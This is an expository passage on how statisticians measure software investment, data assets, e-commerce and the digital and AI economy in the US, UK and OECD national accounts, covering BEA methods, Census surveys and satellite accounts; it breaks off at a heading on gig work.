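BEA had no market price for own-account software, which organizations write for their own use, so it built a price index from programmers' pay and the cost of supplies and assumed that programmers never became more productive. If pay rises by 5 percent and better tools let each programmer write 5 percent more, a given program costs the same as before, but BEA's index rises by 5 percent and measured real investment does not change.

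BEA's price indexes for the three types moved very differently. The index for business own-account software rose by 4.1 percent a year from 1959 to 1998. The index for prepackaged software, which BEA adjusted for quality partly with hedonic methods, fell by 10.1 percent a year from 1962 to 1998. For custom software, BEA combined the two, giving own-account prices a weight of 75 percent and prepackaged prices 25 percent, and the resulting index barely moved. Parker and Grimm say that BEA selected those weights arbitrarily. BEA therefore priced about 64 percent of all software investment in 1998 (own-account software plus three-quarters of custom software) from costs, with no allowance for productivity.

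Grimm and colleagues report that the economist Dale Jorgenson objected to these indexes, arguing that they gave a distorted picture because they made no allowance for better programmers. BEA partly accepted the point. Its economist David Wasshausen told a symposium, recorded in the National Research Council's *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S. Economy* (2006), that BEA had begun to give prepackaged prices a 25 percent weight in the own-account index too. This change captures some productivity growth, but it assumes that a bank's programmers, for example, improve at a fixed fraction of the rate at which prepackaged software gets cheaper.

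BEA also tried to measure productivity directly with function points, software engineers' measure of how much a program does. It bought data on more than 2,000 projects, but the data did not include each project's cost, so BEA could not calculate a price per function point. The productivity figures it could calculate fluctuated from year to year. BEA considered using software publishers' productivity growth instead but decided that the adjustment would be too arbitrary.

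The current-dollar estimate has a related weakness, which matters more now that AI tools write code. If a firm replaced half its programmers with AI and nothing else in the formula changed, the 1999 method would record half as much own-account investment, even if the firm produced as much software as before.

### Asking buyers, asking sellers

Statisticians can estimate how much firms spend on purchased software from data reported by either buyers or sellers, and in the US the two sources gave very different totals for 1998. In a Census Bureau survey, businesses reported $11.8 billion of capital spending on separately purchased software, while BEA's estimate from sellers' receipts was $92.2 billion.

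Grimm and colleagues, and Moylan, in *Estimation of Software in the U.S. National Accounts*, give several reasons. The Bureau's instructions led firms to leave out software that they considered intangible. Firms also follow their own accounting rules, and most treated software as a running cost. One Fortune 500 company told BEA that it never recorded individual purchases of $250 or less, or site licenses of less than $10,000, as assets. Tax rules let firms deduct many small purchases immediately, so they had little reason to record them as assets.

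BEA's choice to rely on sellers seems right, since the software industry had sales of more than $120 billion that year. But sellers' receipts do not show what the buyer did with the software. In 1999 BEA treated only $1.0 billion of $150.9 billion in domestic software sales as going into other products. Moylan writes that BEA had underestimated this amount because the economic census had not asked manufacturers about the services they bought.

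Annual receipts also arrive late, so BEA had projected software sales for recent quarters from the pay of software workers. This overstated sales growth during the technology boom. When BEA replaced the projections in August 2001, lower software investment accounted for about half of the downward revision to GDP growth for 1997 to 2000. BEA then switched to software companies' financial reports and trade data on retail sales for its quarterly figures.

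### Different figures under the same standard

Other countries also applied the 1993 SNA. *Measuring Investment in Software* (Ahmad, 2003) found that doing so added about 1 percent to GDP in most OECD economies in the mid-1990s, but the size of the revision varied so much between countries that many observers doubted the figures were comparable. The OECD set up a task force with members from 19 countries in October 2001, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ran another in parallel.

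In a report by Lequiller and colleagues, the OECD group found that the UK's software industry was 50 percent larger than Denmark's as a share of GDP, yet the UK reported less than a third as much software investment. Of every 100 spent on similar software services, the US recorded 100 as investment and France 50. Lequiller and colleagues estimated that harmonizing the methods could revise GDP by more than 1 percent.

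At the same symposium as Wasshausen, Dirk Pilat of the OECD compared the share of all computer services that each country counted as investment. It was about 4 percent in the UK and 65 to 70 percent in Spain and Greece. Some difference is reasonable, because computer services include consulting that isn't an asset. But a gap that large is hard to explain by what firms were buying, and the OECD report attributes it largely to method. Business surveys produced low figures because company accountants were cautious about what they recorded as investment, while countries that estimated from supply, as the US did, got higher figures.

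Own-account software added to the differences. Japan left it out altogether, and Pilat roughly calculated that including it would add 0.6 percent to Japanese GDP. Some countries counted only programmers' wages, while others added overheads. Price indexes also differed, with measured software prices rising by 30 percent in Sweden and falling by 25 percent in Australia between 1995 and 2000.

Part of the disagreement was conceptual. Some national accountants refused to count as investment the master copy of a program that a company writes to sell copies, because they thought this would count the same value twice. BEA did not count these originals in 1999 either. The task force compared the original to a machine that makes cars. Statisticians count both the machine and the cars that businesses buy as investment, without treating this as double counting. BEA later adopted this view. By the same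 reasoning, a trained AI model that a company uses for years to serve customers is an asset, and the cost of training it is investment.

The task force recommended that statisticians count every license to use a copy for more than a year as investment, however the buyer pays for it. For own-account software, it wanted them to count the costs of every stage from functional analysis through documentation and leave out feasibility studies, training and maintenance. Its first priority for better data was a survey question about total spending on software, worded to fit the SNA's definition instead of companies' own definitions.

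OECD members adopted most of this in principle, but differences in measurement did not explain all of the investment gaps between them. In 2011 Canadian businesses invested 42 percent less per worker in information and communications technology than American ones. *Can the Canada-U.S. ICT Investment Gap be a Measurement Issue?* (2013), by the CSLS, a Canadian research center, attributes only about a tenth of that gap to differences in measurement.

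### Data and AI in the 2025 standard

Under the 2008 SNA, as Singh (2025) summarizes it, a database was an asset but the information in it was not. If a supermarket paid staff to record and organize its sales history, statisticians counted the system that held the records but not the records themselves.

The 2025 edition starts counting the records as assets. In *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, a presentation for the IMF, Strassner distinguishes data from the "observable phenomena" they describe. A customer's visit to the supermarket is a phenomenon, and the stored record of the visit is data. Data count as an asset only if their owner uses them in production for more than a year. The owner's spending to add to an established data set counts as new investment because it prolongs the asset's life.

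Under draft guidance in the UN Statistics Division's *Data Handbook*, data count as investment only if they are digital and bring a business direct economic benefit. Countries will report data and databases as one item, because firms usually produce or buy them together and statisticians would struggle to separate them. When a firm uses data to make something else, statisticians would value the data separately. For example, if an AI company spends $5 million assembling a data set and $50 million training a model on it, the $5 million would count as data and not as part of the model's value.

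AI gets its own line, as an "of which" item within computer software, to show how much of software investment is AI. The new line should have little effect on GDP, because AI programs are software and were already counted as investment. It will not cover the chips and data centers that AI runs on, which the accounts record as equipment and structures. Combining these with AI software takes a separate set of tables, such as the UK's thematic account for AI.

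Filling in the AI line will raise a version of the 1999 problem. Office programs now often include AI features at a single price, so statisticians will have to decide how much of the price is for AI. Many firms also pay for AI by the token or by the month, and own nothing afterward. At the symposium, Wasshausen had raised the same issue with software that companies run on their own servers for customers, and called the distinction between renting and investing a "very fine line". Under the one-year rule, a firm that pays for each use of an AI model is buying an input, so its spending on AI could grow tenfold without adding to its measured investment. The AI company's spending on the model would still count as investment.

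Counting data as investment will change GDP. BEA still follows the 2008 edition, but Santiago Calderón (2026), a BEA economist, has proposed a method for measuring data that organizations produce for their own use. His experimental estimates, which run from 1997 to 2024, raise average US growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year. Over those 22 years, that would make the economy about 1.5 percent larger. Statistics Canada started earlier, and *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025) describes the agency's work since 2019, including refinements to its original method and assumptions.

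The UN Statistical Commission adopted the 2025 SNA in March 2025, with a target of 2029 to 2030 for all countries to introduce it. The target dates are only guidelines, according to minutes of the ISWGNA, the group of international organizations that manages the standard.

According to *2025SNAについて* (2025), by Japan's Cabinet Office, the UK, the EU and some others worried at the Commission's meeting about tight budgets and about figures becoming less comparable between countries. Japan asked countries to share their methods and trial results for the main changes, including data, before anyone introduces them. With software, by contrast, the US had put its estimates into GDP two years before the OECD's task force started work.

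## What counts as an online sale: e-commerce

Counting software as investment raised GDP, but listing online sales separately did not change any total. Retailers already included online sales in the monthly figures they reported to the Census Bureau, and the government did not list them separately, as Supermarket News noted in March 2000. To do so, the Bureau had to decide which sales were online and then get firms to report them.

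### E-commerce, e-business and the "new economy"

When Census staff took up the problem in early 1999, they found policymakers, companies and journalists using several terms interchangeably. That April, in a presentation to the OECD titled *Defining and measuring e-commerce*, Colecchia compared two companies' definitions. General Electric's covered finding customers and managing and fulfilling orders, while IBM's covered Internet transactions, marketing before a sale and support after it. Statistics Canada's *ECommerce Definition* criticized most definitions for suiting marketing better than measurement.

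The Bureau spent almost six months on its own definitions and borrowed heavily from Statistics Canada. Thomas Mesenbourg (2001), in *Measuring Electronic Business*, sets them out. Mesenbourg, who ran the Bureau's economic programs, distinguishes three things:

- E-commerce is the value of goods and services sold over computer-mediated networks, meaning linked devices that communicate interactively.
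- E-business is any process that an organization conducts over such networks, including purchasing, production management and staff email.
- E-business infrastructure is the hardware, software, telecommunications, support services and people that make the other two possible.

If a bookseller sells a $20 book on its website, the $20 is e-commerce. The online training it gives its staff is e-business, and the server that runs the website is infrastructure.

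Unlike e-commerce, the "new economy" never got a definition that could be used on a survey form. President Clinton (2000) used the phrase in passing in *Statement on the First Estimate of E-Commerce Retail Sales*, after citing the number of websites and the information technology industry's share of growth.

Under the Bureau's rule, a sale is e-commerce if the buyer and seller agree online to transfer ownership of something, or the right to use it. It does not matter how the buyer pays. The Bureau counted only transactions with a price, so it left out free software downloads. It generally measured transactions from the seller's side.

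### Hard cases

A purchase counts as e-commerce if the customer places the order online, even if they pay at the shop's counter. A television ordered in the shop doesn't count, even if the customer chose it after reading about it on the shop's website.

The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) also counts a sale as e-commerce if the buyer places the order by email or the buyer and seller negotiate the price and terms by email. For example, a dealer who agrees on the price of a used piano by email has made an e-commerce sale.

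The definition refers to networks, not to the Internet, so it also covers electronic data interchange (EDI). In EDI, one firm's computer sends orders and invoices to another's in an agreed format, often over a private network. For example, a carmaker's system might order brake parts from a supplier without anyone typing a message. Many manufacturers and wholesalers used EDI long before they had websites.

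Sales through a shop's own website count too, but the industry they appear under depends on how the company is organized. According to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a retailer had a separate unit for Internet sales, the bureau listed those sales under "Electronic Shopping and Mail-Order Houses", unless the retailer sold cars. Otherwise, it listed them with the rest of the shop's sales. The online sales of two clothing chains could therefore appear on different lines of the same table.

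The Bureau's wholesale survey counted online marketplaces only if they took ownership of the goods. Most only brought buyers and sellers together, so the Bureau classed them with brokers and agents, which the survey did not cover.

### Two questions on an existing survey

The Bureau's budget for fiscal 2000 had been cut, and it could not afford a separate survey of e-commerce. Mesenbourg writes that it planned instead to add questions to surveys it already ran and publish the first official figures quickly, hoping that its "first mover status" would help it win money to do more.

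In the autumn of 1999, the Census Bureau added two questions to its monthly retail survey, on whether the firm sold online and, if so, how much. Firms reported their total sales in the same survey, so the Bureau could calculate the online share from a single sample.

The Bureau published its first estimate on March 2, 2000, putting online retail sales in the fourth quarter of 1999 at $5.3 billion, or 0.64 percent of the $821.2 billion in total retail sales. E-Commerce Times' *U.S. Releases First National Online Sales Figures* puts the sample at more than 12,000 firms, but Mesenbourg later said it was about 8,000. Nextgov's *Numbers show reality of e-sales* (2000) predicted that the figure would fuel the dispute over whether to charge sales tax on online purchases.

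In October 2000 the Bureau learned that Congress would give it $2.0 million of the $8.5 million it had requested for e-business measurement in fiscal 2001. Mesenbourg considered the strategy at least partly successful.

The quarterly figures soon proved useful because they showed changes over time, which a single survey could not have done. In early 2001, while the press was reporting on failing Internet companies, online retail sales fell 19 percent from the previous quarter. That quarter had included Christmas, however, and total retail sales also fell, by 11 percent. Online sales were still 33 percent higher than a year earlier.

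### Manufacturers and wholesalers

The Census Bureau then added e-commerce questions to four annual surveys. It published the 1999 results in March 2001 in *E-commerce 1999*.

| Sector, 1999 | Total, $ billion | Online, $ billion | Online share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (shipments) | 4,038 | 485 | 12.0% |
| Merchant wholesalers (sales) | 2,541 | 134 | 5.3% |
| Selected services (revenue) | 4,276 | 25 | 0.6% |
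| Retail (sales) | 2,868 | 15 | 0.5% |

Retail had the smallest online sales of the four sectors, though it had received most of the attention. Makers of cars, aircraft and other transportation equipment shipped $140 billion of goods ordered online, more than nine times the retail total. Wholesalers of drugs and druggists' supplies made almost a third of their sales online.

The Bureau concluded that more than 90 percent of e-commerce was between businesses. The surveys had not asked who the customers were, so the Bureau assumed that manufacturers and wholesalers sold only to businesses, and that retailers and service firms sold only to consumers. On those assumptions, sales between businesses made up $619 billion of the $659 billion of e-commerce in the table, or 94 percent.

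The Bureau also warned against adding the sectors together, because the surveys measured different things. Manufacturers' shipments, for example, include goods sent between plants in the same company. The same product can also be counted more than once. If a drug maker sells a box of pills to a wholesaler for $70 and the wholesaler sells it to a pharmacy for $80, both online, the tables show $150 of e-commerce. GDP avoids this double counting. Products are rarely sold to consumers as many times as they are sold between businesses, so the 94 percent overstates how much of the final value of goods depended on business orders.

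Of the manufacturing plants that accepted online orders, 52 percent used the Internet most often and 36 percent used EDI most often. But plants that mainly used the Internet accounted for only 5 percent of the value of manufacturers' e-commerce, while plants that took orders by EDI accounted for 59 percent.

Five percent of $485 billion is about $24 billion, or 0.6 percent of all manufacturing shipments. By that measure, manufacturers made only a slightly larger share of their sales over the Internet than retailers did. The comparison is rough, because a plant that mainly used the Internet may have taken some large orders another way.

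The business-to-business share can be recalculated in the same rough way, assuming that wholesalers' orders were divided like manufacturers'. Excluding the 59 percent of order value that came from EDI plants lowers the share from 94 percent to about 86 percent. Counting only the 5 percent from plants that mainly used the Internet lowers it to about 44 percent. The two results differ because more than a third of the value came from plants in neither group.

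EDI belongs in the total if the aim is to measure how many orders firms handle without phone calls and paper, but not if the aim is to measure what the Internet has changed, because much of this trade would have gone through the private networks anyway. Publishing both figures serves both purposes, and in May 2002 the Census Bureau listed wholesalers' EDI sales for 2000 separately.

### What the figures left out

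The four surveys covered industries that accounted for about 70 percent of economic activity. They left out agriculture, mining, construction, utilities and about a third of service industries. They also left out wholesalers that do not own the goods they sell, a group that made 44 percent of wholesale sales in 1997 and included the new electronic marketplaces. The Bureau had drawn a sample of these wholesalers but had no money to survey them.

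The Census Bureau had even less to report on e-business. In June 2000 it sent a supplement to some 50,000 manufacturing plants, asking about more than 25 processes they might run over a network. Most of its budget request went unfunded, so it had no plans to repeat the questions for 2000 or 2001. It also put its work on infrastructure on hold. Mesenbourg thought that understanding these processes and their effects was probably far more important than adding up online sales, but sales were easier to define and firms already kept records of them.

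The OECD made a similar choice. Its experts drafted definitions of transactions and business processes, and in April 2000 the member countries' working party agreed to proceed with transactions and leave processes for later (Roberts and Bishop 2003, *OECD work on standards for measuring electronic business*). Three years later another expert group was still drafting the questions on processes.

### Mesenbourg's lessons

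Mesenbourg thought the six months spent on definitions had been worthwhile, but some of the terms confused people filling in the form. In a small cognitive test of the manufacturing supplement, many plant managers did not know the word "extranet", a network that a company shares with selected outsiders. "Computer-mediated networks" confused them too, so the Bureau changed it to "online networks". Even so, a few manufacturers who filed their forms over the Internet reported that their plant had no network connections.

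Most of the Bureau's business surveys go to a company's accounting department, which knows what the firm sold but may not know how the factory schedules production. So the Bureau addressed the manufacturing supplement to plant managers, and Mesenbourg expected that future questions about e-business would need new surveys aimed at managers or technology officers.

Online sales were hardest to measure in services. If a travel website sells a $500 ticket and keeps $50, its revenue could be recorded as $500 or $50. Accounting rule makers were restricting the use of the larger figure at the time, so a firm's reported online revenue could fall sharply with no change in its business.

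His last lesson was to start small and use existing surveys. That approach got the Bureau a figure within months and let it compare online sales with the total. It also limited the Bureau to what those surveys could collect, so the program measured sales well but little else.

### The OECD's narrow and broad definitions

The OECD, whose definitions many national statistical offices follow, also had to decide how to treat EDI, and at first it adopted two definitions. The narrow one covered orders over the Internet, and the broad one covered orders over any computer-mediated network. As in the US, neither depended on how the buyer paid or received the goods. OECD (2025), which introduces the organization's latest guidelines, reproduces both definitions.

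| How the buyer places the order | Narrow, 2001 | Broad, 2001 | Single definition, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EDI over a private network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automated telephone system | No | Yes | No |
| Typed email | No | Unclear | No |

Two definitions made countries harder to compare, and as technologies merged it became harder to tell which kind of network had carried an order. In 2009 the OECD replaced them with a single definition, limited to orders placed by "methods specifically designed for the purpose of receiving or placing of orders". The new definition included EDI but excluded typed email, because no automated system processes it. The US retail series still counts email, so it is slightly broader than the international standard.

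Other countries depart from the standard. Thailand counts typed email orders in some surveys, Mexico counts both email and social network orders in its economic censuses, and Brazil's survey of firms includes social media platforms.

In 2025 the OECD kept the 2009 wording and revised the guidelines, which now require an order to be both remote and automated. Orders through an app count. Orders at a touchscreen in a restaurant do not, because the customer is already there. An order through an AI chatbot counts if the chatbot handles it through a structured, automated process, but an order to a human employee in a chat window does not. The seller would know how the order was handled, but the customer might not, so a household survey could have trouble applying the rule.

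Under the guidelines, if a seller makes a $100 sale through a marketplace that charges a $15 fee, the marketplace should report only the $15. Otherwise the sale would be counted twice.

### The retail series since 2000

The Bureau's retail series now covers 27 years. In *E-Commerce Retail Sales*, from the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, sales in the first quarter of the series, at the end of 1999, are $5.2 billion after revisions. Sales in the latest, the third quarter of 2026, are $335.7 billion, which FRED gives as 17.2 percent of retail sales. Neither these figures nor the 0.64 percent that the Bureau first published is seasonally adjusted. Online sales in the Christmas quarter of 2025 were about 70 times those in the Christmas quarter of 1999, without adjusting for inflation.

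Seasonally adjusted online sales were $347.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026). PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports that online sales grew by 10.4 percent over the year, compared with 5.6 percent for all retail sales.

The growth has not been steady. During the recession of 2008–09, online sales were lower than a year earlier for three quarters in a row, according to FRED. They jumped in the pandemic, and FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* shows their seasonally adjusted share rising from 11.9 percent in the first quarter of 2020 to 16.3 percent in the second. The share then slipped to 14.2 percent by the spring of 2022 and did not pass its 2020 peak until the third quarter of 2025.

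The share covers only retail, which excludes restaurants, so it leaves out meals ordered through an app. It also leaves out online travel agencies, financial brokers and ticket agencies. The Bureau surveys about 10,800 firms, and those that respond account for roughly 68 percent of the estimated online sales. It imputes the rest from similar firms or from a firm's own past reports.

Since April 2025 the estimates have also excluded businesses without paid employees, such as a person who makes jewelry alone and sells it online. The Bureau removed these businesses from the estimates for earlier years too, so the change did not cause a break in the series.

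The basic rule has lasted because it depends on where the buyer and seller reach agreement, not on the device they use. Mesenbourg's 2001 list of devices already included "Internet-enabled cellular phones". When people began shopping on smartphones years later, the Bureau could count those sales without changing its definition of e-commerce.

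## Satellite accounts and free services: the digital economy and AI

The Census Bureau's figures for online sales do not show how much the digital economy adds to GDP. If an online shop buys a lamp for $60 and sells it for $100, e-commerce sales rise by $100, but the shop has added at most $40 to GDP. The figures also leave out the companies that make the computers, software and networks behind the sale. Statisticians build satellite accounts to measure activities like this one, which cut across industries.

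### What a satellite account is

A satellite account is a set of tables beside the national accounts that regroups their figures around one theme. The national accounts have lines for hotels, restaurants and airlines, for example, but none for tourists, who buy part of what each of them sells. BEA has built satellite accounts for tourism, outdoor recreation and the marine economy. The marine economy made up 1.8 percent of GDP in 2022, according to *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026).

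When BEA began counting software as investment in 1999, it changed GDP and every ratio that uses GDP. A satellite account does not change GDP, so BEA can publish a trial definition, ask for comments and revise that definition the next year.

Most satellite accounts only regroup activity that GDP already includes. BEA describes its digital economy figures as data pulled out of the core accounts and combined. A satellite account can also extend GDP by counting something that GDP leaves out. BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists a 2023 research paper on adding the services that households get from their own digital goods.

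### How BEA built the digital economy account

BEA published its first digital economy estimates in March 2018. *Defining and Measuring the Digital Economy* (Barefoot, Curtis and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agency made them.

BEA first defined the digital economy as having three parts: the infrastructure that computer networks need, e-commerce, and digital media, meaning the content that people create and view on digital devices. Its analysts then looked for these in the supply and use tables of the national accounts, which show which industries make each product and who buys it. They chose just over 200 of about 5,000 product categories.

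Many categories mix digital products with others. One, for example, covers both home video games and electronic toys that BEA does not consider digital. The full method is to estimate the digital share. If the toy and game category is worth $10 billion and video games make up 70 percent of it, $7 billion belongs in the account. Estimating the share requires data from outside the tables, and in 2018 BEA had neither the data nor the resources to do it. Instead, it included all of each category that it considered primarily digital and left out the mixed ones.

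The last step is to estimate output, value added and jobs for each industry that makes the chosen products. If an industry sells $100 billion of products and $30 billion of them are in the account, BEA assigns 30 percent of the industry's value added and jobs to the digital economy. For an industry with value added of $60 billion and 400,000 employees, that gives $18 billion and 120,000 jobs. This method assumes that digital products need the same inputs and labor per dollar of sales as the industry's other products. The assumption is doubtful in industries that do both digital and non-digital work, and it probably makes the job figures less reliable than the output figures.

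### What the first version left out

BEA's definition of the digital economy included data centers and chip factories, but its estimates left out all buildings because BEA could not separate digital ones from the rest. The estimates also left out Internet-connected appliances. BEA's example was a refrigerator that can order groceries but is still mainly used to keep food cold.

The estimates also did not explicitly include rides and rooms that people sell each other through apps. BEA's national accounts captured their value, but it was unclear how much of a taxi ride was digital. BEA also left out the advertising revenue of free websites, which GDP captures, because it could not tell how much of all advertising revenue went to them. The list of hardware followed product codes from 2007 and included cassette tapes.

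On this basis the digital economy produced $1,209 billion in 2016, or 6.5 percent of GDP, a little more than wholesale trade. It employed 5.9 million people. Infrastructure made up 89 percent of the total, and e-commerce and digital media made up the other 11 percent.

The digital economy grew by 5.6 percent a year from 2006 to 2016 after adjusting for prices, compared with 1.5 percent for the whole economy. Much of that gap arose because digital prices fell while other prices rose. In current dollars, digital output grew at roughly the same rate as total output until 2014. An error in the price indexes for computers and software would therefore distort the account's estimates of real growth.

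BEA selects products, while the UK government's *Defining and measuring the UK digital economy Phase 2* proposes selecting enterprises. The first tier contains enterprises in industries that directly produce digital content or technology. The second contains enterprises that make something else but buy a similarly digital mix of inputs. An insurer that relied heavily on software could fall in the second tier, and all its business would then count, whereas BEA would count only the software the insurer wrote.

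### From 6.5 to 10 percent, and then nothing

In BEA's later headline figures, the digital economy appears to grow rapidly. Its share of GDP was 6.9 percent for 2017 (Benton Institute, *Digital Economy Accounted for 6.9 Percent of GDP in 2017*), 9.0 percent for 2018 (BEA, *How Big Is the Digital Economy?*, 2020) and 10.0 percent for 2022 (Highfill and colleagues).

These numbers do not form a consistent series. BEA estimated 5.9 million digital economy jobs for 2016, 5.1 million for 2017 and 8.8 million for 2018. The differences do not measure actual job losses and gains, because BEA revised the underlying accounts before the second release and widened the scope before the third.

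Nicholson (2020) explains in *New Digital Economy Estimates* that BEA widened the scope of its digital economy account because such an account should in principle include everything related to the digital economy, and BEA had so far counted only primarily digital products. The new version added e-commerce margins, the difference between what online sellers pay for goods and what they charge. The 2018 version had counted margins only at businesses that BEA classed as electronic markets.

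BEA recalculated earlier years with each release, so the digital economy estimates within a single release are comparable over time. Differences between the headline figures of different releases mostly reflect changes in method.

The account's last release came out in December 2023. BEA announced the end of the account in July 2024, according to *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics*, its list of products affected by budget or resource limits. The American Statistical Association also reports that BEA stopped the account.

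The same list includes some older tables. In 2008 BEA's *Prices and Output for Information and Communication Technologies* page offered four tables, on final sales of computers, final sales of software, software investment and prices by type, and the contribution of all this technology to growth. BEA discontinued the matching tables for software in July 2024 and for the other two in September 2025. GDP still includes the spending, but during an AI investment boom it is now harder for outsiders to see how much of GDP growth comes from computers and software.

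Satellite accounts are easy to start and obvious candidates for cuts because no budget or treaty depends on them.

### Why free services add little to GDP

The production boundary determines which activities count as production. The asset boundary, which decided the software case, applies only to purchases already inside the production boundary. A restaurant meal counts as production, but a meal cooked at home does not, even if both are cooked the same way. Services that companies give away are also excluded because, as Barefoot and colleagues note, the national accounts leave out whatever is provided at no cost.

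A search engine still earns money from advertisers. Suppose a shoe company pays a search company $1 million for advertisements. The search company's value added rises by $1 million and the shoe company's falls by the same amount, because advertising is an input, like leather. GDP includes the shoes but does not count the advertisements separately. If people then search twice as often and the shoe company pays no more, GDP does not change.

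A free chatbot without advertisements adds even less to GDP. If an AI company spends $50 million on electricity and rented computers to answer free users' questions, its suppliers' value added rises by up to $50 million. The company earns nothing from these users, so its own value added falls by $50 million. The two changes cancel out, however useful the answers were. Subscriptions do count toward GDP, since someone pays for them.

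Free services can lower GDP when they replace paid ones. A traveler who compares flights on a website no longer pays a travel agent. A smartphone, though not free, replaces a camera, a music player and a game console that people used to buy separately.

GDP misses what economists call consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they do pay. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 a month to them. GDP records $20, and the surplus is $30. If the company makes the chatbot free, GDP falls by $20 and the surplus rises to $50. GDP accurately measures market sales, but it is a poor guide to whether the user is better off.

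### Do free services explain slow productivity growth?

US output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.3 percent a year over the next decade. Free online services spread quickly during the second period, so some economists suspected that productivity growth had not really slowed and that the statistics were missing the new output.

Surveys of what people would accept to give up free services suggest that the benefit missing from GDP is very large. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers found that in 2017 the median American would have wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. For 250 million adults, that would be more than $4 trillion, or about a fifth of GDP, for search alone.

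Estimates that stay closer to the rules of GDP are much smaller. In research listed by BEA, Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik treated free content as payment to viewers for watching advertisements. This would have raised real GDP growth from 1.42 to 1.53 percent a year between 2005 and 2015, which would close less than a tenth of the 1.5-point gap. The decline of free print partly offset the rise of free digital content.

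The economist Chad Syverson argued in 2017 that missing output does not explain the productivity slowdown. By then the slowdown was reducing output by $3 trillion or more a year, far more than the estimates of surplus then available. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, but not by more in those that used or produced more information technology.

BEA's figures lead to a similar conclusion. BEA initially estimated that the digital economy averaged 6.2 percent of GDP between 2005 and 2016. For unmeasured growth in that sector to add 1.5 percentage points a year to GDP growth, the sector's real growth would have to be about 24 points higher than BEA reported (1.5 ÷ 0.062), or about 30 percent a year for a decade.

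The large survey estimates are good evidence that free services make people much better off, but they do not show that missing output explains the slowdown after 2004. GDP leaves out the consumer surplus on everything, including tap water and antibiotics, so adding it for search engines alone would make the recent past look better than it was. Missing output can explain the slowdown only if GDP missed more of it after 2004 than before.

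In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has so far had little effect on aggregate productivity growth, and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Brookings has called for satellite accounts that show household time use as well as AI capital and services. Such accounts would at least record the hours people spend using free chatbots, though GDP assigns those hours no value.

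### The UK's AI thematic account

In August 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that the economy had grown by 0.4 percent in the second quarter. Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026) called the data the clearest sign yet that Britain was benefiting from AI. The evidence was indirect because the information and communications sector, which contributed almost half of the growth, also includes broadcasters, phone companies and publishers.

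ONS has no separate industry category for AI. It gives each business an industry code based on its dominant activity, so a property company's investment in data centers appears under real estate, as ONS explained that month in an article on data centers. The UK national accounts will not use a new set of codes before 2031. Even then, ONS expects no improvement for data centers, because it will still classify businesses by their dominant activity.

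A single data center is also split among the asset categories for buildings, computer equipment and software, each of which includes many other assets.

Statisticians can sometimes get around this with records from other sources. The UK's energy department matched electricity meters to data centers that serve outside customers and counted 221 in 2020 and 239 in 2024, an increase of 8 percent. Data centers' electricity use rose by 41 percent over the same years, so the number of buildings is a poor measure of the amount of computing.

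Another approach is to list the companies instead of relying on industry codes. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* does this because frontier technology firms make up a small part of many industry codes and the majority in few. This makes the statistics harder to compare over time, since the definition may change whenever the government updates the lists.

On September 21, 2026, ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* set out a plan for a satellite account of AI, which the UK calls a thematic account. The account will follow the principles of the core national accounts and track AI-related investment, production and use. ONS has chosen several AI-relevant product categories and explained each choice. It labels the work as not official statistics. The 2008 international standard for national accounts, which the UK still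 uses, does not mention AI.

ONS lists definition, residency and economic ownership among the problems it still has to solve. Definitions of AI differ in ways that would change the total. Highfill and colleagues compare four from official bodies. The US patent office's definition includes AI hardware, so a specialized chip counts as AI. The OECD's definition covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions, which a chip alone does not do. The Census Bureau's definition lists data analytics, which could include much ordinary business software.

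Residency matters because GDP covers production by businesses that operate in the country, whoever owns them. If a London law firm subscribes to a chatbot from a company in California, the subscription is an import, and the value added counts toward US GDP. If the Californian company employs researchers in London, their work is part of UK GDP, but the model they help build may belong to the parent company abroad.

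The accounts attribute an investment to the asset's economic owner. One firm may own a data center's building and cooling system while its tenants own the servers inside. When an operator leases servers, ONS records the investment as the operator's under a financial lease and as the leasing company's under an operational lease. The type of lease can therefore change which industry the investment counts toward.

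### The American plan

The US accounts have no line for AI either, according to BEA's *Research Spotlight*. Highfill and colleagues found no product category in the supply and use tables that contains only AI, although the tables are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blades for woodworking. The categories for chips, software, computer services and research all combine AI with other products, so BEA would have to estimate AI's share of each, a step it skipped in 2018.

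The data for those shares are limited. Trade statistics put AI chips in the same categories as other chips. BEA could use the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia or, if it had the money, buy revenue figures from a market research firm. A government survey asked about AI research spending for 2019, and 2,590 companies reported some, but the questions have not been consistent since. Highfill and colleagues expect that changing government surveys to measure AI separately would take many years.

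The AI buildout relies heavily on foreign chips, servers and networking equipment, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). GDP subtracts these imports, as it does imported computers. An account of AI investment would include an imported server at full price, while an account of AI production would leave it out, so the two could give very different estimates of AI's size.

In June 2026, BEA director Arora promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year (Arora 2026). They are to cover data center construction, algorithm development and energy use, among other activities. Two months earlier, Highfill and colleagues had still written that one could argue for including data center construction. Whether it is included will matter a good deal for the headline figure, as adding e-commerce margins did for BEA's digital economy estimate.

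The OECD's handbook on digital supply and use tables, published in November 2023, gives other countries a common starting point. It covers the digital economy as a whole, so each country will still have to decide which part of that economy counts as AI.

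## What counts as gig work: survey questions that failed

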